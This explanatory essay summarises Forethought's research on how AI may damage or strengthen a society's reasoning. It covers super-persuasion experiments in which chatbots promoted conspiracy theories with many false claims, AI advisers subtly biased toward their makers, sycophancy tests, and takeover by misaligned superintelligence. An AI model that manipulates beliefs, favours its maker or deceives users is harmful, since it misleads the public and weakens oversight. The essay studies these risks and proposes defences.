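# Forethought on AI as a threat and an aid to how societies reason

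## Who Forethought is and why it wants to act on public reasoning now

Forethought is a small research nonprofit that studies how people should prepare for very rapid progress in artificial intelligence. Much of its work concerns the dangers such progress could bring, such as AI-assisted coups, and what a good future would look like if the world got past them. It has also long been interested in how AI will affect the way people work out what is true. Its researchers think AI could badly damage a society's ability to understand its own situation but could also greatly improve it, and that people should start working toward that improvement now.

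The usual word for this subject is "epistemics". Forethought uses it to mean how people make sense of the world and figure out what is true, including how they form beliefs, check them and decide whom to trust. "Collective epistemics" is the same thing for a whole society, so it also covers scientific journals and election debates.

### Where the view comes from

The main ideas predate Forethought's papers. In *Project ideas*, a blog post from January 2024, Lukas Finnveden gave three reasons to expect help from AI. First, people might be able to trust an AI system's motives more than they can trust one another's, although Finnveden noted that this would require progress on controlling AI systems' goals. Second, thorough investigations would take much less effort. Third, researchers can control what information an AI system has seen, which they can hardly do with a person, so they can test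 whether it reaches the right answer to questions that are new to it. Finnveden also warned of the risk of superhuman persuasion and of people using AI filters to shut out views they dislike.

A second post by Finnveden, *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?*, followed in August 2024 and credited many of its ideas to the researcher Carl Shulman. It distinguished AI that helps people understand the world (forecasting, policy analysis, philosophy) from AI that helps them build new technology. Building technology usually gives quicker feedback on whether something worked. It is also easier to model precisely with mathematics, easier to split into specialised parts and less political. If the two kinds of work differ this much, a funder or a laboratory might be able to speed up AI for understanding the world without equally speeding up AI for building technology. Finnveden suspected this would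 be good, because new technologies cause accidents and fall into the wrong hands, but was not confident.

Forethought published its two founding papers on the subject in March 2025. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, appeared on 11 March and includes AI's effect on reasoning in a long list of challenges. *AI Tools for Existential Security*, by Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt, followed on 14 March. Forethought summarises it as a case for speeding up AI tools that improve judgement and help groups work together. In December 2025, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt wrote *The first type of transformative AI?* with Oly Sourbut, on the order in which AI's big effects will arrive.

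A week later, Forethought began a series of "design sketches" for particular tools. It credits the sketch on collective epistemics, dated 25 December 2025, to Cotton-Barratt, Vaintrob and Sourbut, and a sketch on personal assistants, dated 29 January 2026, to the same three and Rose Hadshar. Two further essays appeared in the newsletter in 2026 under Forethought's name alone. *The good, the bad and the ugly* describes the ways AI could help or harm, and *AI for AI for Epistemics* covers what changes once AI systems do most of the work of building such tools.

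### A century in a decade

An intelligence explosion, as Forethought uses the term, is a period in which AI does much of the world's research, so that decades of progress happen in a few years or less. MacAskill and Moorhouse ask readers to imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 squeezed into ten years. The Cuban Missile Crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision forced within twenty-four hours would have been quite different and much riskier. The faster pace is a problem because people wouldn't think or learn ten times faster, and elections would still happen only every few years.

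They take this seriously because they expect AI research effort to grow far faster than human research effort, which Forethought estimated in March 2025 was growing about 4% a year. The efficiency of running an AI model of a given quality was rising about tenfold a year, and the stock of chips for running models was growing about 2.5-fold. MacAskill and Moorhouse multiplied these trends to estimate that the effective number of AI researchers could grow 25-fold a year. In their model, which allows for ideas getting harder to find and researchers duplicating each other's work, a century of progress in a decade takes roughly a 600-fold rise in total research effort. In their cautious scenario, AI effort grows only fivefold a year once it has matched human effort, which still comes to about ten million-fold over the decade. Because drug trials and other slow experiments will not keep pace with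 thinking, they allow for a further factor of ten. That factor is assumed rather than measured, but the forecast would hold even if it were much larger.

MacAskill and Moorhouse use the term "grand challenges" for the developments that would follow, which would force consequential, hard-to-reverse decisions and so affect how well the future goes. Their list includes AI takeover, highly destructive weapons, extreme concentration of power, the legal status of digital minds and the ownership of resources in space. It also includes epistemic disruption, their name for AI's good and bad effects on individual and collective reasoning.

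The other entries depend on this one, because somebody has to notice each challenge, understand it and choose a response, often quickly. Better judgement would therefore help with all of them, and even with challenges that nobody has thought of yet and so can't specifically prepare for. Finnveden had already reasoned that most of the risk of AI seizing control or humanity going extinct comes from "unforced errors" by people who underestimate the danger, since almost nobody with power wants either outcome. If people were going to hold reasonable, well-calibrated beliefs about AI takeover, Finnveden's own probability of it would more than halve.

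That is a personal estimate, and it relies on people avoiding a danger once they see it. But the head of a laboratory may judge the risk correctly and continue anyway, because otherwise a rival will get there first. MacAskill and Moorhouse list such races to the bottom as a separate grand challenge. Better information makes an agreement to slow down easier to reach and to check, but it doesn't remove the incentive to race.

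### The argument against waiting

Many people who expect superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, think nearly all of this can wait. As MacAskill and Moorhouse describe the argument, most of the challenges arise only after superintelligence exists. If it is misaligned, so that it pursues goals its makers did not intend, it will take over and the other challenges will no longer matter. If it is aligned, people can ask it to solve them. On this view, alignment is the only problem that needs work today.

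They accept this reasoning for some problems. They see little point in funding more manual searches for drug candidates if AI is about to transform drug discovery, and they think nanotechnology can mostly wait too. But they reject two of the steps in the case of public reasoning.

The first claim is about timing. AI does not have to be superintelligent to flood a society with persuasive falsehoods or change whom people trust, and Forethought thinks AI that can do this might well arrive before anyone can use AI to govern the disruption competently. Finnveden made the same point more cautiously in 2024, saying that nobody knows whether AI will be able to analyse these problems before it can cause them. MacAskill and Moorhouse don't estimate the gap, which could be short because a model that can construct a misleading argument can often spot one too. But the argument needs only a fair chance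 that the harm comes first, because so much would then depend on decisions made in the meantime.

The second assumption is that good advice, once it exists, will reach the people who need it and change what they do. New institutions and treaties take years to negotiate. Procurement rules or data privacy concerns may prevent officials from using the best systems. In early 2025, US and British civil servants doing sensitive work could not easily use models that were available to the public. Others may have access but not want the advice. MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that politicians can already consult impartial experts, yet choose advisers largely for loyalty, acquaintance and ideology. Politicians would apply the same preferences to an aligned superintelligence. This half of the reply is stronger than the first because it relies on how governments behave today and doesn't require a forecast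 about AI.

Finnveden had also suggested that now might be an unusually good time to build trust in AI-based methods, because nobody yet knows which side they will support in most controversies. People can therefore agree that a method is reliable on its merits, before its results contradict their views and give them a motive to deny it. A reputation also takes time to earn, so an institution that hopes to be trusted during an intelligence explosion has to start building its record well before.

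Some projects may not be worth starting early. *AI for AI for Epistemics* predicts that whoever has enough computing power will eventually be able to build strong reasoning tools quickly, which somewhat weakens the case for writing the software by hand today. The case for starting early is strongest for work that moves at human speed, such as earning trust, changing procurement rules and collecting records of good human judgement.

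### Three paths to advanced AI

In their December 2025 essay, Vaintrob, Cotton-Barratt and Sourbut argue that AI will transform many things, and that the early changes will affect who holds power and what tools people have when the later ones arrive. The best thing to do now therefore depends on the order in which these changes happen, which they illustrate with three hypothetical paths.

On the path it calls the silent intelligence explosion, AI has modest effects until a breakthrough sets off very rapid progress, and the world suddenly faces superintelligent agents that may be hostile. Governments and public debate still look much as they do today when this happens. Someone who knew the world was on this path would prepare to automate safety research, perhaps try to arrange a coordinated slowdown, and leave most other problems for later.

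In a turbocharged economy, AI systems first take on larger and larger tasks across many industries. Fortunes grow, many people lose their jobs, and societies learn by trial and error how to live with AI agents of roughly human ability. By the time the intelligence explosion comes, AI is a major political issue and quite different groups may be in charge. Useful preparation would include legal frameworks for AI agents and protections for the balance of power.

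If AI changes epistemics first, it becomes part of how people find information, make decisions and coordinate, more as background infrastructure than as a tool they choose to use. Done well, this would help people understand their strategic situation better than anyone does now and might make deliberation possible on a very large scale, but done badly, it would leave many people with assistants that mislead them. This path strengthens the case for plans that involve ambitious cooperation and weakens the case for those that rely on today's ways of making collective decisions.

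Forethought thinks the best case for concentrating only on superintelligence, where the highest stakes may lie, rests on two beliefs. The first is that progress will be too fast for other transformations to develop and spread before superintelligence arrives. The second is that people worried about AI safety have the most leverage on the silent path, where few others would be paying attention and the strategic background is fairly predictable. Forethought answers the first by arguing that existing systems already seem close to what several of the transformations would need, that technology seldom advances in large jumps, and that people can take up a new product quickly once it is good enough. It answers the second by arguing that other paths offer leverage too, and that the safety community often seems poorly placed to help in a silent explosion. Later researchers, with far more AI labour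 to draw on, can work on the later transitions, but only people already aware of the issue can work on the first.

The three suspect that superintelligence gets too much attention because it is easier to picture than a world that has already changed a great deal, though they do not call the focus on it clearly wrong. They say they are more confident that the order matters than they are in their guesses about it.

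They also think people can change the order. The silent path looks unusually dangerous to them, and developing better epistemic tools sooner might move the world off it. This part of the proposal is the most open to attack. A commenter on *AI for AI for Epistemics*, crediting the researcher Steve Byrnes, objected that making AI systems better at judging evidence also makes them better at research, including AI research. Pushing for epistemics first could then hasten the explosion it is supposed to precede, though the commenter doubted that the trade-off is one for one. Finnveden's posts contain a partial answer, which is to favour methods that draw out abilities a model already has over methods that add new ones. This reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, because anyone can use these methods for other purposes.

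### Which path the world is on

Developments in 2026 have strengthened the case for expecting very fast AI progress. In Forethought's newsletter *ForeWord* on 9 November, James Tillman described models that keep improving when they get far more computing power for a single task than they ever used on one in training. He says the laboratories figured this out in the previous twelve months. Before then, a company that wanted to use an enormous amount of computing on one important problem had to train its model on many tasks that each needed a similar amount, which it could rarely afford. Now it can train on tasks that need less computing and reserve the heavy use for the problems that matter most to it. The search for more efficient AI algorithms is an obvious candidate. Nine days later, Forethought's Tom Davidson responded to a report from the AI evaluator METR, arguing that the evidence for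 advanced AI arriving sooner is also evidence that an intelligence explosion is more likely.

This weakens the reply to the "too fast" argument, because it leaves less time for anything else to happen first. It also supports Forethought's worry about timing. Tillman expects the new kind of scaling to come more easily in fields where incremental progress is easy to recognise, such as mathematics and hacking. Such progress is not easy to recognise in political judgement and ethics, so AI's ability to change the world may be growing faster than its ability to advise on the changes.

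But the pure form of the silent path, in which effects stay modest until a sudden break, no longer fits well either. AI already drives a growing share of research and software development, and millions of people consult it to understand the world. *AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper and colleagues, 2026), which has thirty authors including the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, treats the threat to humanity's collective capacity to form accurate beliefs as a problem in its own right. The beneficial version of epistemics first is lagging, and weak models are no longer the main reason. Forethought judged in 2026 that current models could already power many useful reasoning tools, and that several had not appeared because nobody had done the work to build them.

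## How AI could damage a society's reasoning

Many of the tools that could improve public reasoning do not exist yet, but persuasion is already a large industry. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that perhaps ten billion dollars a year is spent on propaganda and hundreds of billions on digital advertising. Advertisers learn quickly whether a message worked, so they can keep improving it. MacAskill and Moorhouse's 2025 paper describes four kinds of damage that AI could do, only one of which depends on people being persuaded by an argument they should have rejected.

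### Four harms

Forethought calls the most familiar threat "super-persuasion". Once AI can write fluent arguments for false claims and aim them at narrow audiences, anyone can have the equivalent of an army of skilled lawyers, lobbyists and marketers to promote any claim, however wild. People without strong defences would then believe more falsehoods. Governments and other established powers could use super-persuasion, as could fringe groups.

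People who know that AI can argue well for anything may instead develop "stubbornness against persuasion" and stop treating a good argument as a reason to believe its conclusion. This is a sensible defence for someone who can't tell sound arguments from clever unsound ones, but it also leads them to ignore accurate warnings and good policy advice. Even if every propaganda campaign failed, AI advice could still be useless because nobody would listen to it.

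This worry is older than Forethought's work. *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (2022) raised the possibility that awareness of AI's role in producing information would reduce trust in all of it. A commenter on Forethought's 2026 essay *The good, the bad and the ugly* made a similar point about convincing fakes. On this account, much of the damage from fakes occurs when people correctly realise that they can't tell what is real and fall back on whatever their own side believes. But MacAskill and Moorhouse note that people who know about deepfakes can be more careful with images from sources they don't recognise or trust. This works as long as they have some sources that deserve their trust.

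A third danger is "viral ideologies", bundles of ideas that spread widely despite being false or harmful. The belief that Jews murdered Christians to use their blood in rituals lasted for centuries, and belief in witches led to tens of thousands of executions in early modern Europe. Some ideologies are hard to dislodge because they require believers to ignore or reinterpret contrary evidence. AI could search for ideas with these properties far more aggressively than people ever have. It could also weaken a check on error. Badly mistaken beliefs tend to make it harder to earn a living, but that would matter less if machines did most of the work.

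Finally, a society might ignore important new ideas. Rapid intellectual progress could produce, in a short time, several discoveries as unsettling as heliocentrism or the theory of evolution. Taking them seriously might be destabilising, but MacAskill and Moorhouse think the bigger risk is that institutions carry on as before, out of inertia or because powerful people benefit from the old methods. This risk is worse if the public has learned to discount clever arguments from AI, because it will probably discount the correct ones too, including any that show its plans rest on a mistake.

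### Damage by accident and damage on purpose

*The good, the bad and the ugly* adds to this list and separates unintended harms from deliberate ones. Some of the unintended harms come from changes in the world. If technology changes fast enough, even the best AI tools may not let people keep up, and the crises that follow may leave them too frightened to think clearly.

Other risks come from the information people receive. In fields where answers are hard to check, AI can produce large amounts of plausible but wrong material without giving people an equally easy way to find the errors. Fake video and audio make evidence harder to verify, and faster competition between ideas may favour attention-grabbing ideas over true ones. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (2026) lists an "epistemic flood" among its threats and covers institutions as well as individuals, since institutions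 may become worse at understanding and answering the public.

AI could also produce content so absorbing that some people rarely leave it. In the extreme case, everything they learn about the world would come through their own AI systems. Despite today's filter bubbles, most people still run into opinions they dislike. Forethought worries that AI could cut people off from such opinions almost completely, which would make it hard to organise large groups around any shared problem.

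The last unintended harm the essay describes is dependence. People who hand their thinking to AI may lose the ability to do it themselves. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* that everyone already relies on scientists and journalists, because nobody has time to master every subject. The Google researchers worry more about losing the checks on that reliance, because AI agents could come to produce knowledge that no human reviews. People might also trust a poor tool too much, either because it arrived first or because they can't see that it misleads them.

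The first deliberate harm Forethought describes is propaganda, which may not be obvious. A company or government could give a popular model a slight bias and reach millions of users through ordinary conversations, including those with AI companions. Later models trained on the model's output could inherit the bias. Another approach is to attack the ways people find things out, for example by spreading doubt about an honest institution, sabotaging a useful tool or burying an important fact under technicalities. If the authorities can also use surveillance to read everyone's messages and punish signs of unwelcome thinking, people may become too afraid to explore such thoughts at all.

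Many of these abuses don't require bad intent. A company might use its own profits as a training signal for a model without noticing that this teaches the model to favour the company.

### What the persuasion experiments found

MacAskill and Moorhouse cite an early, seemingly encouraging experiment in which short conversations with OpenAI's GPT-4 reduced people's confidence in a range of conspiracy theories by about 20%, an effect that lasted a couple of months. The result shows that AI can change beliefs that many people thought were fixed. But GPT-4 argued only against the theories, so it is unclear whether the truth helped or whether a chatbot could have talked people into them just as easily.

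Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, studied what makes chatbots persuasive. They ran three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK, using 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with statements on an issue, discussed the issue with a model instructed to argue for one side, and rated the statements again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. Models told only to be as persuasive as they could moved opinion by 8.3 percentage points relative to the control group, and models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved it by 10.6 points. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model, and between 36% and 42% of the conversation's effect remained a month later.

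Tailoring arguments to the individual, which many people fear most, added less than half a point of persuasion on average. This counts against the part of the case for super-persuasion that relies on narrow targeting. The number of checkable claims in a conversation mattered much more, and each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points of additional persuasion. Model size also mattered, but less than the training developers did after pretraining. Two versions of GPT-4o differed by 3.5 points, more than the team would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

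When models made more claims, the claims tended to be less accurate. Fact-checks rated 81% of all the models' claims accurate, but for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o the share fell from 78% to 62% when the researchers asked it to rely on information. They estimated that a system built for maximum persuasion would move opinion by 15.9 points, and that nearly 30% of its claims would be inaccurate. The falsehoods probably weren't what persuaded people, because when the researchers told a model to invent information, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. The errors seem more like a by-product of making so many claims, so a campaign could spread many falsehoods even if nobody running it wanted to lie.

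The technique also requires few resources. Hackenburg and colleagues took a small open model and had a second model pick the most persuasive of at least a dozen possible replies at each turn. This made the small model at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Safeguards at the largest companies would do little to limit such a system.

Political opinions are often neither true nor false, so these results don't settle whether AI can increase belief in false claims. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans, reported in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and fact-checks in every experiment rated roughly nine in ten of these theories false. The researchers then instructed a chatbot to argue either for or against the theory.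 There was no control group without a persuasive conversation, because in earlier experiments of this kind, the beliefs of people who discussed an unrelated topic had changed almost not at all. The table gives the average change in belief on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | Participants | Chatbot told to argue for the theory | Chatbot told to argue against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | 1,092 | +13.6 | −12.1 |
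| Standard GPT-4o | 814 | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate arguments | 818 | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | part of a group of 1,272 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | part of the same group | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | part of the same group | +20.9 | −18.5 |

On average, then, the truth had no consistent advantage unless someone built one in. In the first two experiments, participants even rated the arguments for the conspiracy theory as stronger and more informative than the arguments against it. The exception was GPT-5.2, the fourth model in the last experiment, which usually argued against a theory when the researchers told it to promote one, and belief fell by 14 points. So a company can build a capable model that resists this kind of misuse, although the other three companies had not.

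Banning false statements helped, but GPT-4o still raised belief a little when it was told to use only accurate arguments, because it could choose true facts and leave out the context that would have made them harmless. A tool that checks claims one at a time would miss this. Among the three newer models that complied, Claude made the fewest false claims when promoting a theory (41%, against more than 80% for the other two) but raised belief the most. This fits the finding from Hackenburg's team that a chatbot can persuade without falsehoods.

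Some of the results are more encouraging. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved at least 40 points when the chatbot argued against a theory, compared with 7% when it argued for one. After a second conversation corrected the false claims, people who had heard the case for a theory believed it less than they had at the start, though in ordinary life not every lie is followed by a correction. People also seem to be more careful about what they pass on than about what they privately believe. In the last experiment, which also asked participants to write a mock social media post, the share who said they would publish a post supporting a theory fell by 24 percentage points after a chatbot argued against it. Arguing for a theory raised that share by no more than about nine points with any model.

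Costello and colleagues' results also give some support to the worry about stubbornness. People who trusted AI less were harder to mislead, but also harder to correct. This correlation doesn't show that exposure to AI persuasion makes people more distrustful, but it is what one would expect if distrust led people to resist true and false claims alike.

All of these people took part in online studies, and those in the conspiracy experiments had chosen theories they were already unsure about. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people will voluntarily sit through long, fact-heavy political discussions with a chatbot. They may be too doubtful, since their participants stayed for an average of seven turns when they needed only two to be paid. But people taking a survey have few distractions.

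Evidence from outside the laboratory mostly concerns people's exposure to AI. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the second *International AI Safety Report* that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week. Marchal and colleagues cite an estimate that AI wrote all or part of about 9% of articles published by US news outlets. A persuader who controlled these systems would have a very large audience, but neither figure shows that AI has changed anyone's beliefs.

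### Offloading and sameness

*AI Epistemic Risks*, the 2026 review by Yang and colleagues, describes three mechanisms: persuasion, cognitive offloading (handing mental work to a machine), and feedback loops between people and AI systems. The researchers think each mechanism is likely to make the others worse. They treat the evidence as stronger for some effects than for others, saying that feedback loops are already making people's ideas and expression more alike, but describing cognitive decline as a risk and the splitting of society into separate information worlds as a possibility.

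It seems right to be cautious about claims that AI causes cognitive decline. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports the researcher Gerlich's finding that frequent users of AI tools do worse on measures of critical thinking, and that offloading (leaving mental work to the tools) statistically accounts for part of the link. But people who dislike hard thinking may use AI more. The paper calls for controlled and long-term studies, because nobody has established how much conversational AI contributes to sustained offloading.

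*A Narrow Review of the Research on AI's Negative Impacts* summarises a 2025 essay-writing experiment by Kosmyna and colleagues that comes closer to testing cause and effect. Participants who wrote with AI help showed the weakest connectivity between brain regions in the frequency bands associated with attention and working memory, and most couldn't accurately quote their own essays. This is good evidence that they were less engaged while writing, but much weaker evidence of lasting harm, since people often can't quote text that someone else largely wrote for them.

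AI could homogenise how people write and think, because millions of people consult a small number of models, write with their help and publish the results, which later models then learn from. This is a problem for collective reasoning because groups correct their errors partly by including people who make different ones. If everyone consults the same source, everyone picks up its mistakes and fewer people are in a position to notice them. People who write alike don't necessarily hold the same beliefs, though, and beliefs matter most here.

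### How confusion helps a small group gain power

Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, connects these harms to the danger that a few people will end up making all the important decisions. In *Extreme power concentration*, a 2025 profile for the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, she points out that nearly everyone would lose from this, including most people who are powerful now. They therefore have good reason to work together to prevent it, and so anyone seeking that much power has good reason to stop them from understanding what is happening.

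Hadshar calls this "epistemic interference", although some of it would be unplanned. AI companies and governments may keep their most important work secret. Events may move so fast that only those with the best AI systems can follow them. People may come to rely on AI advisers that subtly favour the companies that built them. Someone with superior AI could lobby each member of Congress individually, offering money and campaign help as well as arguments. The persuasion experiments found small effects from personalised arguments but did not test offers like these, so they provide only limited reassurance.

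In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi recorded in December 2025, Hadshar responded to the objection that people would simply distrust what an AI told them about the powerful. She replied that people believe plenty of what they read on the internet, and that there may be so much information that they have to use AI to filter it. She said people might abandon outrageously biased systems and so escape the worst outcomes, but she was more worried about bias too mild to provoke that reaction. The conspiracy experiments give some reason to take this worry seriously, because participants in the first two rated the chatbot as about equally unbiased whether it argued for a false theory or against it.

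Hadshar also thinks the general public may matter less than some smaller groups that keep power in check, such as journalists and the Supreme Court. In her scenario, the United States still holds elections. Biased AI systems help the parties choose their candidates, who compete over how much money the state will give to people who no longer have jobs. Most voters are getting richer and don't object. A few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment, and shape what people believe about issues like whether AI systems deserve rights.

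The scenario relies on machines replacing almost all human labour, which would take away the public's power to strike or withhold taxes. Hadshar describes epistemic interference as the least studied of three routes to concentrated power, alongside outright power grabs and economic forces. She says it probably wouldn't lead to the extreme outcome by itself. It matters because it would make the other two routes harder to notice and resist.

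A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum, responding to Lizka Vaintrob's post about *The first type of transformative AI?*, warned that governments would probably get powerful reasoning tools before the public does. A government with authoritarian leanings could then use its superior strategic insight, without any deception, to make its hold on power permanent, and might never reveal that the technology existed. MacAskill and Moorhouse had described a similar ability, which they called "super-strategy". It includes playing opponents off against each other, finding loopholes and predicting what rivals will do.

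This is a serious objection to the hope that better reasoning tools will make the world safer, because here the tools work as intended. Making them more truthful would only make the government more effective. Vaintrob agreed that building the right applications is not enough, because it also matters who has access to them and who adopts them. She said she and her colleagues had thought about such questions less than she would like.

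Another reply in the thread argued that checking whether a proposal would concentrate power is often easier than devising one that would, so outsiders with similar tools could catch a scheme that took great skill to design. Fairly wide access to those tools might then be enough protection. The reply conceded that this works only if the government's activity is mostly visible, and that a skilled planner could make it hard to know what to look for. Hadshar's profile suggests sharing the best systems widely where that is safe, and otherwise giving them to several trusted bodies, such as Congress and independent auditors. Those bodies would need access before one government had pulled far ahead, because that government would then have little reason to grant it.

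## The tools Forethought proposes and the case for speeding them up

Outsiders can keep watch on a powerful government or company only if they have the tools to do it. In Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt argue that people can influence when such tools arrive. They want far more people to work on speeding up the AI applications that make the world safer. Their goal is existential security, a state in which the risk of human extinction, or of a permanent collapse in humanity's prospects, is low. Some applications would help rival groups coordinate, for instance by negotiating a treaty and checking that everyone keeps it. Others would address a particular danger, for instance by automating AI safety research or detecting new viruses. The rest are "epistemic applications": forecasting, collective epistemics and philosophy.

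Forecasting tools would warn people about new technologies and their strategic consequences. If one had a strong public record, rivals might also accept its forecasts as a common starting point. Tools for collective epistemics include AI fact-checkers and systems that assess how truthful other AI systems are. AI for philosophy would help people think through moral questions or work on them directly. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt include it because a society could make a catastrophic moral mistake without noticing, and because a superintelligent system with poor philosophical grounding could go badly wrong. AI for philosophy is also the least developed idea. Of the 19 tools in Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026), the closest to philosophy is a Socratic coach for people in tricky situations.

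### Why a few months could matter

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt don't expect anyone to bring an important application forward by decades, because companies usually build valuable products soon after they become possible. They think extra effort might speed up the most profitable applications by only weeks or months, but might speed up those that are less profitable or harder to picture by many months or even years.

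Forethought argues that getting a tool slightly earlier can still matter when AI is improving quickly. A few months may separate a weak model from a much stronger one, so a tool that lags by that much does its job worse. A small speed-up can also change which of two capabilities arrives first. Suppose AI that can plan a hidden power grab will arrive in March, and a tool for spotting such plans would normally arrive in June. Bringing the tool forward by four months would hardly affect the long run of technology, but the tool would arrive in February, before the threat.

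Speeding up a defence works only if it and the danger would otherwise arrive at about the same time, and it is hard to know in advance when that will be so. For persuasion, the danger has already arrived before many of the defences. Chatbots can now talk people into conspiracy theories, while many of the proposed defences exist only as sketches. The argument is stronger for dangers still to come, such as the "super-strategy" that MacAskill and Moorhouse describe.

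### How to bring a tool forward

Forethought thinks people can target four parts of the development process. It excludes learning algorithms because improving them would speed up every application at once.

The first is data, because AI systems learn from examples, and good examples of careful judgement are scarce. Someone could collect documented mistakes in decision-making to train a system that helps people avoid them. Researchers could save their working notes as well as their finished papers. Better evaluation also helps, because developers can train a system against any score a computer can calculate, and can compete to raise it. Ideally, training against the score would improve the intended ability without improving many others.

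Developers can also improve a model's performance with scaffolding, software that splits a task into steps and gives the model tools for each. The next generation of models often makes such software obsolete, but it may be worth building if it helps during a critical period.

As AI takes over research, progress on an application will depend more heavily on how much computing power people assign to it. The leaders of AI companies and governments will make many of those decisions, so Forethought wants to win their support early. Forethought later predicted that computing power will be enough to build strong tools, which makes these decisions look more important.

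Finally, a tool may work well and still go unused because it has an awkward interface, an unknown brand or poor privacy protection. People can fix these problems before the underlying AI is ready.

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025), in *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security*, argue for speeding up helpful AI applications rather than slowing down harmful ones, although they call both differential AI development. A main reason they give is that most of the work of speeding up helpful applications needs nobody's permission. If one company agrees to stop developing a harmful application, another can take its place, and a campaign to slow a technology creates opponents among people who have good reasons to want it.

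Forethought accepts that the market could make efforts to speed up these tools redundant. A charity might build something that a company was about to build anyway, or automation might soon make the same work very easy. Forethought replies that markets can take a year or two to adjust, and that people can choose applications that markets reward poorly. It also prefers good datasets to software written for one model, because the datasets should stay useful for longer.

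### Five tools for public reasoning

Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) describes five tools for collective epistemics. One of them, "community notes for everything", would extend a system on X, where volunteers write short corrections to posts and X displays a correction if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. In Forethought's version, a browser would show such notes anywhere on the internet. AI systems would write them and link to longer reports with sources. Other AI systems would predict whether a large consensus of readers would find a note helpful, so that it could appear before many people had rated it. Readers' reactions would then show whether the predictions were right.

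Rhetoric highlighting would flag subtler problems, such as selective quotation or misused statistics. The software would identify the explicit and implied claims in a text, look up the works it cites, and underline the most serious faults, with a one-line explanation for readers who want it. Writers could run the same check before publishing. The tool might catch some of the true but misleading arguments that GPT-4o used to promote conspiracy theories.

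Reliability tracking would assess people and organisations. It would collect a public figure's past statements and check whether the factual claims matched primary sources, the predictions came true and the promises were kept. Vague statements are hard to score, and Forethought's best guess is that the tool should average over their plausible meanings. Public figures might also protect their scores by saying only boring things or deleting old mistakes, so the tool would have to track those tactics too. The tool's makers would also have to avoid being sued.

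One of the proposed "epistemic virtue evals" for AI systems is a flip test, in which a model judges the same situation twice with the companies' names swapped, to show whether it favours its own maker. Swapping the user's apparent opinions instead would reveal sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Other tests would measure calibration, meaning whether things a model calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. A "pedantic mode" test would extract every claim that a careful reader could take from an answer and penalise any that could be read as false. Forethought doubts that most people would look up the results, but journalists might, and developers could train their models to do better on the tests.

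Provenance tracing would let a reader click on a claim and follow it back through its citations to the original data, with a reliability score for each link. It could also expose groups of sources that only cite each other. Forethought sees no obvious technical obstacle, but errors could accumulate when models build on other models' judgements. The system would also be hard to start because it would be most useful at large scale.

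Forethought expects most of the benefit to come from changes in what people choose to say. People often gain by lying where lies are common and rarely punished. If most public statements are honest, a suspected lie is unusual enough to be worth investigating, so honesty is the better strategy. Making claims easier to check might move a society from the first situation to the second. The mechanism is plausible, but Forethought supports it with an analogy to corruption rather than with data.

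Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) on strategic awareness adds three tools that it expects organisations to adopt before consumers do. One would be as easy to use as a search engine and would answer questions about the future as well as a superforecaster (someone with an exceptional forecasting record). Another would simulate a situation hundreds of times to show what a decision might lead to. The third would automate open-source intelligence, the analysis of public information, to explain what an organisation is doing and what it stands to gain. Forethought's best guess is that these tools would do more good than harm, but it warns that they could help schemers and rich users could buy better foresight than everyone else.

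### What constant checking would cost

AI companies charge for their models by the token, which is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. Forethought works out the cost of rhetoric highlighting for someone who reads 30 pages an hour, with 20 sentences on each page. It assumes that the software calls a model five times per sentence and uses 1,000 tokens each time:

30 × 20 × 5 × 1,000 = 3,000,000 tokens per hour of reading

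At December 2025 prices, Forethought estimated that this would cost at least $1, and perhaps tens or hundreds of dollars, depending on the model. Few people would pay that for everything they read. A community note might need only 1,000 tokens, which Forethought priced at $0.01 to $0.10 with a high-quality model. A $0.10 note on a post with 5,000 readers would cost 0.002 cents per reader.

Highlighting could also be cheap if readers shared the cost. Checking 30 pages would take three million tokens, which would cost $30 to $300 at the price Forethought assumed for notes. If the software checked the pages once for 10,000 readers, the cost per reader would be 0.3 to 3 cents. Prices may also fall. If they followed the tenfold annual efficiency gain that MacAskill and Moorhouse reported, the same check would cost $3 to $30 after a year. Cost is therefore a barrier for private documents and obscure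 articles, but much less of one for a popular newspaper.

### AI-written notes on X

X let AI systems start writing Community Notes in September 2025, three months before Forethought published its sketch. R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026) reports that 24 AI accounts had written 31,464 notes by the end of March 2026, or 7.4% of all notes. In June, one AI writer produced 41% of proposed notes and 52% of those that X displayed, according to Miller, Baxter and colleagues' *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026). These researchers work on Community Notes and built the writer.

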